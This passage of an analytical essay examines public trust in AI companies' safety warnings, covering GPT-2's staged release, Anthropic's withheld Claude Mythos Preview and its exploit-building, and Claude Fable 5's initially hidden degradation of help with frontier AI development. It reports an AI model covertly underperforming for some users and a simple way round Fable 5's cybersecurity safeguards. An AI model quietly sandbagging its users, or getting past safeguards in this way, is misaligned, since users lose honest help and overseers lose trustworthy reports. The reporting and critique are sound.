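Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern in two more American samples of over 600 people each. The more threatened people felt by the other party, the worse they thought its motives were, while their view of their own party's motives stayed the same. If this holds for AI, someone who thinks a company may kill everyone will find it hard to believe that its managers mean well, and a programmer who thinks safety campaigners want to ban open models will doubt the campaigners' motives too. But the surveys can't show whether feeling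 threatened causes the suspicion or the other way round.

Most people, though, would sooner call an opponent stupid than wicked. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) reports four studies with 1,660 Americans. In the first, liberals and conservatives rated how many of their opponents various insults described, from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Insults about intelligence averaged 4.44 and insults about morality 3.67. One explanation is that people assume they see the facts as they are, so they think anyone who disagrees must have missed something.

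These two insults match the two calculations. A sceptic who accepts that the firm means what it says will look at the cost of the precaution and call the firm irrational, while one who doesn't accept it will call the firm dishonest. Nobody has run studies like these on software developers and AI safety researchers, so the size of the effect among them is unknown. Their disagreement is also much milder than a war or an election.

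### Pascal's mugging

The calculation is awkward because a large enough possible harm justifies the precaution even when the risk is absurdly small. If the harm rises from 1,000 units to a trillion, for example, the precaution is justified at a risk of 1 in 100 billion. Sceptics sometimes accuse safety researchers of exploiting this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes religious belief a good bet. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.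 Almost everyone thinks he shouldn't, but philosophers don't agree on why. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations.

A 10% risk is far too high to raise this problem. Lewis (2023) points out in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. Even 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, is a hundred times higher. The objection has more force against people who argue that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs everything else because trillions of people might live in the future, but Jones's calculation counts only people alive today.

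*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* makes a better version of the objection. It argues that the chance of making a difference is what matters. In its example, God tosses a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the toss. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance therefore also has to show that a particular precaution or career would reduce that chance.

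The post concludes that one person's chance of making a difference is high enough to matter, and a reader added that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each of them cuts it by one in a million on average. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to each person saving 8,000 lives. But the calculation assumes that their work reduces the risk at all.

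## Withholding a model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but kept the full version from the public because people might misuse it. In April 2026 Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview. Many technical people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, and this shaped how they took Anthropic's warning.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

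OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any passage a user gave it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), users usually needed a few tries to get a good result. About half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of that size, but held back the full model, its training data and training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. OpenAI didn't claim to know that this would happen. It called the decision "an experiment", wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted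 that some other researchers could build a copy. It thought a delay would at least give people time to discuss how to publish risky research.

The headlines were about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web compared the fuss to the Cuban Missile Crisis and collected researchers' complaints. Yann LeCun joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. Matt Gardner pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists early access to the results, but no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

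Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision to withhold GPT-2 "Malicious BS". In an article from The Verge that The Lowdown Blog (2019) republished, she also said that such secrecy put academics "at a big disadvantage", because training such a model takes expensive computing power and data. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision and wanted rules for publishing dangerous research, even if GPT-2 wasn't especially dangerous.

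OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had built their own copies of the full model. Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners studied the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

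GPT-2 became the standard example of a false alarm because OpenAI released the full model, no disaster followed, and within a few years millions of people were using far better text generators. But OpenAI's report on misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI wrote it on the day it released the full model, so the report could only cover what people had done with smaller versions and other groups' copies.

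OpenAI's defenders describe the episode as practice. They argue that a company that waits until it has a dangerous model before working out how to release it will have to improvise, and that practising on a weak one has few drawbacks. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought at the time that the staged release hadn't been particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that companies then released their models with safeguards instead of withholding them.

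OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was reasonable as a rehearsal, and OpenAI described it honestly in its announcement. But most people saw only the headlines, and the next company to withhold a model would have to persuade people who remembered them. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, a reader of security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog called the decision "pure marketing hype" and cited GPT-2 as the precedent.

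### What Anthropic said Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the program's developers don't know about it, because the developers have had no days to fix it.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a few in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which parts have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. If an attacker gave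 a start about two billion places away from any real one, the arithmetic overflowed, and the system treated that number as both below the gap and above everything already received. It then deleted the only gap on its list and tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine. Finding this flaw and several dozen lesser ones took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

The model's ability to build exploits worried Anthropic more. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers then fixed. Opus turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

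Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify. For many of the findings, they published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal what the document says, but it lets anyone who sees the document later confirm that it existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since.

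Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also said that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards.

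### Why sceptics thought it was hype

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic put a new frontier model on general sale with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that the same people had been repeating the "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years, and that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the scare.

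The release is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had said in April that it was working towards releasing the model. The rise in valuation is better evidence that Anthropic gained from the alarm, though it doesn't show that the alarm was false.

Newport accepted that AI had created real security problems but doubted that Mythos had changed much. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he noted that GPT-4 could already exploit known vulnerabilities in 2024, and that Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. He called Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on a standard security test, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, "solid incremental progress". He also reported a researcher's objection that the Firefox attacks worked only with some of the browser's usual protections switched off.

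A modest rise in a test score can still make a large practical difference, because small errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 93% of the time will complete the attack about 10% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete it about 38% of the time. Newport's test measures single tasks, so it can understate how much better a model has become at completing a whole attack.

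Schneier and David Lie complained more specifically that Anthropic hadn't said how often Mythos raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of cases. But a tool that also flags thousands of harmless pieces of code would create too much useless work for its users. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier compared the evidence to a "highlight reel". He and Lie still thought that holding the model back was "evidence of seriousness". Their main objection was that a private company was deciding alone whose software to protect first.

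Anthropic (2026) has since reported that, by November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from its models and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. That is a good record, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and the 94.2% figure covers every Claude model, not only Mythos Preview. It also counts bugs that were already known and low-risk bugs that developers are unlikely to fix.

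Some people suspected that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone and presented the shortage as a precaution. The price fits this theory. Partners who had used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Even Anthropic's defenders said it was struggling to meet demand for its existing models. A shortage doesn't rule out a real danger, though, and no public evidence shows how much each influenced the decision.

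### AISLE's test with small models

The most widely quoted evidence against Anthropic came from AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding bugs. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models the code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models he tried found the flaw that Anthropic had presented as a major success, in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. One small model also worked out most of the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field comes from the whole system around the model, including the experts who run it.

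AISLE had made the task much easier by first choosing the right piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview started with an entire program and had to locate the relevant code. Fort acknowledged this difference and wrote that his tests didn't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

A second weakness emerged two days after Anthropic's announcement, when Fort, at a reader's suggestion, also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. In 12 of 18 runs, they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. The earlier result of eight detections out of eight is therefore weaker evidence of skill, because a model that flags all code as vulnerable would have achieved it too.

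Newport nevertheless presented the test as two separate findings, one by Fort and one by the chief executive of Hugging Face. A reader pointed out that the chief executive had only been quoting Fort. Schneier and Lie cited AISLE too. Several experts therefore appeared to have reached the same conclusion independently, when they were partly relying on the same experiment.

Fort then ran a much better test. He wrote a simple program that gave every source file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 of them, to one of OpenAI's cheapest models with no hint about where to look. After another round of checks by the same model, hundreds of possible bugs remained. Fort writes in *System Over Model* that he reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real ones, including a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. All of AISLE's work that weekend cost less than $100 in model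 fees. The pseudonymous researcher clearbluejar repeated the method with models running on local machines and reported in *System Over Model, Tested* that the models found the FreeBSD flaw but buried it under false alarms.

This answers much of the objection about isolated code. Cheap models can find serious bugs in large programs if somebody competent sorts through the results, so Anthropic's claims about bug-finding alone didn't justify much alarm. The case for withholding Mythos depends more on its exploits. For the FreeBSD flaw, an attacker could insert only about 300 bytes at a time, too few for Mythos Preview's planned attack, so the model split it across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, although some suggested other, untested ways round the limit. Fort thought this was where Mythos was really ahead. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and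 colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks was a main reason for restricting it.

### An outside test and the cost of waiting

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced AI, gave Mythos Preview a series of hacking tasks. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

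The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. But a month later, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version had completed the company takeover in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three.

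These results rule out the possibility that Anthropic made up the model's abilities. They are compatible with Newport's view that the model was one more step in steady progress, since AISI described a big improvement in a field that was already moving fast. Maintainers of important software had noticed rapid improvement too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports were obvious rubbish until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Mythos Preview wasn't on public sale, so other models must have produced many of the good reports.

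Another reply to the charge of hype is that Anthropic gave up sales by withholding its best model during a commercial race. In the earlier trust calculation, a warning is more convincing if it would be expensive to fake. This one certainly cost Anthropic money, but perhaps less than it appears. The $100 million was in credits for Anthropic's own product, which cost less to provide than their face value and gave some of the world's largest companies a reason to become paying customers. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it may not have been able to make many of the lost sales anyway.

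Some safety researchers who believed the warning thought Anthropic had delivered it badly. The Glasswing website, with its list of famous partners, looked like a product launch. They argued that Anthropic could have arranged access quietly and let AISI announce the results, as AISI does for other models. They also complained that only about six of the more than 200 pages in the model's official safety report covered hacking tests, and that those tests compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's other models. One of them said that companies rarely give up money for ethical reasons, so a sceptic who knew nothing else about Anthropic would be right to suspect a stunt.

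Others replied that nobody wants a manufacturer to keep quiet about a fault until it can prove the danger to everyone. Both points are fair. Anthropic had good reasons to warn software developers and governments early, but it could have done that without a launch campaign. Independent results would have persuaded more of the people who already distrusted it.

### What has happened since

Anthropic gradually widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, whose first members had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale that month, also had limits. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for access with fewer restrictions.

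Open models, which anyone can download, have been catching up. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, open models should have reached a similar level between early October and early November. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore seems to have given defenders a head start of months, as Anthropic had expected when it wrote that such abilities would soon spread.

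Attacks have increased too. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many.

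AISI's results and the autumn's attacks both count against the view that the Mythos announcement was only marketing. If it had been, outside testers should have found little that was new, and the spread of similar models should have made little difference to crime. Newport's reading fits the evidence better, since he would expect more attacks of familiar kinds as models improve, without any sudden break, and this is close to what the British centre saw. Anthropic had warned that AI could make attacks "much more frequent and destructive". They have become more frequent, but there is no sign yet of a wave of attacks through previously unknown flaws, which was the prospect that made Mythos Preview so alarming.

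Anthropic can answer that its partners fixed the worst flaws before criminals could find them. As with the Y2K repairs, a quiet year can't settle the question by itself, but the repair figures weaken this answer. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of only 629 that developers had patched, about 12%. The count leaves out flaws that Glasswing members fixed in their own products, and there may be many more of those. Still, thousands of reported flaws apparently remain unpatched in software that anyone can inspect, and criminals don't seem to have exploited them on a large scale.

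The hashes may eventually allow a better test. Anthropic has published 7,349 of them, and reveals the flaw behind each one when its disclosure period ends. Investigators could then check how many of those flaws criminals had independently found and used before a fix was available. A large number would mean the head start mattered. If criminals had used almost none, even after open models had caught up, the flaws were probably much less useful to attackers than Anthropic feared.

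## Limiting help with AI research: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with more safeguards. One safeguard made Fable 5 less helpful to people building frontier AI, and Anthropic had designed it so that they wouldn't know. This could be a safety measure if AI is about to speed up its own development, but otherwise it mostly hindered Anthropic's competitors.

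### The visible limits and the hidden one

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists three subjects on which Fable 5 would hand requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. Separate AI systems called classifiers scan each conversation and trigger the switch. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and expected it in fewer than 5% of sessions.

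A fourth subject appeared only on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page technical document published with the model. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage by quoting it in a blog post, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). According to the passage, Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. These limits would "not be visible to the user", and Opus would not take over. Instead, Anthropic might alter the request before it reached the model, adjust the model's internal calculations while it answered, or change a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

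The reason for the limits was a concern in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, that the company's work might help other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about companies willing to break those terms.

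Anthropic explained the secrecy only after people had complained. Willison (2026) reproduced its statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that if a safeguard is visible, an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the company has to block a wide range of similar requests, including many innocent ones. A hidden safeguard gives the attacker much less to learn from, so it can be narrower, and Anthropic could release the model sooner. The argument is coherent, but it applies at least as well to hacking and biological weapons, where Anthropic had chosen visible limits.

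### A safety measure or a commercial one

Suppose, with invented figures, that a competitor needs 12 months to build a model as good as Anthropic's current one. If Fable 5 would double the competitor's speed, withholding its help delays the competitor by six months. If Fable 5 would make the competitor only 5% faster, the delay is about 17 days, but the inconvenience to researchers is the same.

Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself*, its warning about recursive self-improvement, on June 4. To someone who took that warning seriously, the new limit was an obvious next step, because Anthropic couldn't slow the whole industry by itself but could avoid giving less careful developers its best tool for going faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the warning seriously, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models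 with Fable 5, even if some were commercial.

Critics saw the five days between the warning and the launch very differently. *Anthropic ships Fable 5, the model it just warned us about* (stephenvantran, 2026) called the sequence a revealing "two-step". Willison wrote that the justification for the hidden limit "still feels pretty science-fiction to me", and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. If self-improvement isn't a danger, the restriction is hard to explain except as protection for Anthropic's business. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch.

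Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he saw "market entrenchment tactics" mixed in with reasonable safety policies. Will Brown of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic were telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research," according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

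People could reject Anthropic's policy without dismissing self-improvement as fiction. Lambert wrote that Fable 5 showed there were "no immediate walls" in training language models, but that recursive self-improvement wasn't quite the right way to think about what comes next. In a thread that Willison quoted, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued for making self-improving AI available to as many people as possible, because he feared the power that one company would gain by keeping it to itself.

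### The objection to secrecy

Many of the critics usually side with Anthropic. Goldman reported that they included AI safety experts. Much safety research involves training models or studying how training changes them, so safety researchers couldn't tell whether Fable 5 would treat their work as frontier development.

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 requests and gets 50 poor answers, all because of the model's ordinary mistakes. If a hidden limit might be responsible, the researcher has to wonder about all 50. Somebody comparing two training methods might abandon the better one because Fable 5 had written a weak version of it. Testers wouldn't have been sure whether they were measuring the model's ability or Anthropic's interference.

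Mowshowitz made a similar calculation. He thought a visible limit on 0.3% of requests would do less harm than a hidden one on 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate, that made people worry about 3%. He called the secrecy a serious mistake but considered the restriction itself legitimate. Lambert also objected more to the secrecy, writing in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he had "lost more trust over the silent manipulation" than he would have over restricted access.

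Lambert also called a model that gets less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". That is true from the user's point of view, though Fable 5 was doing what its developer intended. It was odd for Anthropic, a safety organisation, to build such a model on purpose, because safety researchers have spent years looking for models that pretend to help while holding back.

Mowshowitz answered that every AI company already shapes its models in ways users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid sex and violence. But a user can usually tell when a story is tamer than requested, whereas a hidden flaw in training code could waste weeks of work.

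Anthropic disclosed the policy, which a company intent on secret sabotage could have hidden. This counts only slightly in Anthropic's favour, because the launch announcement listed the subjects its safeguards covered and left this one out.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune.

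Under the new policy, Fable 5 passes flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Companies that connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they choose to have another model answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, describes this policy. It also discloses that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, although the launched version did not increase that distress.

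Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category. The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, still objected. In *Behold Mythos!*, it asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that compete with Microsoft's. Lambert wanted unrestricted access for academics and non-profit researchers, much as Anthropic had promised some biologists.

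The greater openness brought more false alarms, as Anthropic had warned. One of Lambert's readers asked why so few people had followed up a little-known 2012 paper on machine learning, and the classifier flagged the question. The biology filter had already been making similar mistakes. Understanding AI found that on the Wednesday after the launch, Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" over to Opus, though it answered normally the next day. These examples don't show how often the filters made such absurd mistakes.

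Users can at least report a mistake they can see. Lambert said he could now test Fable 5 on his own work and see whether he was restricted. Some other critics also softened their views. According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball was disappointed by the episode but thought that Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

### Whether the limit could have made AI safer

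Anthropic's reasoning was less certain than its policy suggested. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that "it isn't obvious" whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe. Slower progress gives governments more time to write laws and researchers more time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. Faster progress might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It might also bring very advanced AI sooner, before even more plentiful computing power could make progress more sudden.

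Limiting only some developers could combine these advantages, if the limits affected the right ones. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as its main target. But a filter on requests can't easily distinguish a Chinese company hiding its identity from a doctoral student in Ohio. OpenAI and Google have their own strong models, so they needed Fable 5 less than a university or start-up did. The restriction may therefore have been least effective against some of the developers best able to build dangerous AI.

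Anthropic's assessment of the model also seems to conflict with its policy. According to the system card, Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz noted that the model was apparently too weak to trigger Anthropic's own safeguards against automated research but strong enough for the company to stop others from using it for such research.

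The two positions are compatible if a smaller speed-up already matters. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Willison's term "science-fiction" therefore seems too dismissive. But competitors would still have had Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, so they would have lost only Fable 5's extra help. The delay in the earlier example would probably be well short of six months.

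Howard's objection is harder to answer. If self-improving AI is dangerous, the company with the best model is most likely to produce it. Anthropic stopped its customers from using Fable 5 for frontier development but continued to use the underlying model for its own. Howard argued that if you really want to slow things down, you "should ensure your org can't use it". Under Anthropic's policy, he wrote, the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

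Anthropic could give its usual answer, that a rival would take the lead, and add that staying ahead gives it time to make its systems safe. This argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and would use the time for safety. Outsiders had some reason to doubt the quality of its checks. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

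The restriction should therefore have had little effect on anyone's trust in Anthropic. As in the earlier example of a firm that withholds a model, it would be evidence of honesty only if an honest firm were more likely to do it than a dishonest one. But an honest company worried about self-improvement and a dishonest one worried about competition would both want to limit their rivals. Limits on Anthropic's own use, checked by outsiders, would have been far more persuasive because they would have put Anthropic itself at a disadvantage.

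### The government takes Fable 5 offline

Two days after Anthropic backed down, the US government went much further than Anthropic had. An export-control order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to a source familiar with the company, cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, the government had given it 90 minutes to do so.

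The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

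Anthropic argued that this was a narrow bypass, not a general way to unlock the model's hacking abilities. It said in June that if a danger like this justified withdrawing a product, nobody would be able to release a new model. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

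Stanislav Fort had used much the same argument against Anthropic in April, after testing small models. Anthropic's version was stronger in one respect, because it was answering a specific complaint about a model with safeguards, and the government hadn't shown that the bypass gave access to the abilities that had made Mythos Preview alarming. But Anthropic, like Fort, had run the comparison itself and had an interest in the result.

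The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and more help with testing them. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

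To people who had thought the Mythos warning was hype, Anthropic's response was ironic. The company had told the world that models of this class could be dangerous, but when the government treated one as dangerous, it said that weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic was also now in much the same position as its own customers, who had lost access to something useful because someone else considered it a risk. It complained that the government's order had come without details of the threat, much as researchers had complained that Anthropic would limit Fable 5's help without telling them.

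People worried about AI could instead find it ironic that the government had shown it could take a frontier model off the market within hours, but had used that power over a minor hacking technique. As Anthropic described it, the order did not concern using AI to build more powerful AI.

Anthropic responded that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter agreed about the need for a predictable process. But in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it questioned the wisdom of such intervention at all, because approval might end up going to a small number of companies' models. (The newsletter disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.)

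The settlement inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier was meant to block a technique that, by the company's own account, had never given anyone an ability they couldn't get from a weaker model.

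## Warning of extinction while building the technology

Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it also sells some of the most capable AI in the world. Many outsiders take this as proof that the company doesn't believe its own warnings. They argue that nobody who thought a machine might kill their children would go to work to build it.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a different reaction in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wrote that someone who takes the danger seriously will naturally ask "IS THIS SOME KIND OF DEATH CULT?" on finding that the people building AI take it seriously too.

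Both reactions assume that the danger would go away if these people stopped. Someone who expects others to build the technology regardless can sincerely fear it and still take part.

### The argument for building it anyway

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In January, he had similarly described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

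If powerful AI is coming anyway, it matters who builds it and how. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to people who picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

A careful company could make its own models safer this way, but its rivals' models could still cause a disaster. Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy and competes for staff who care about safety. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

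This is Amodei's own account, but it is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. It is less clear that a rival would give up six months of progress to please job applicants. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Still, people who have spent years on AI risk take jobs at Anthropic, including Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character.

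Amodei also concedes that although the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### When a careful firm lowers the risk

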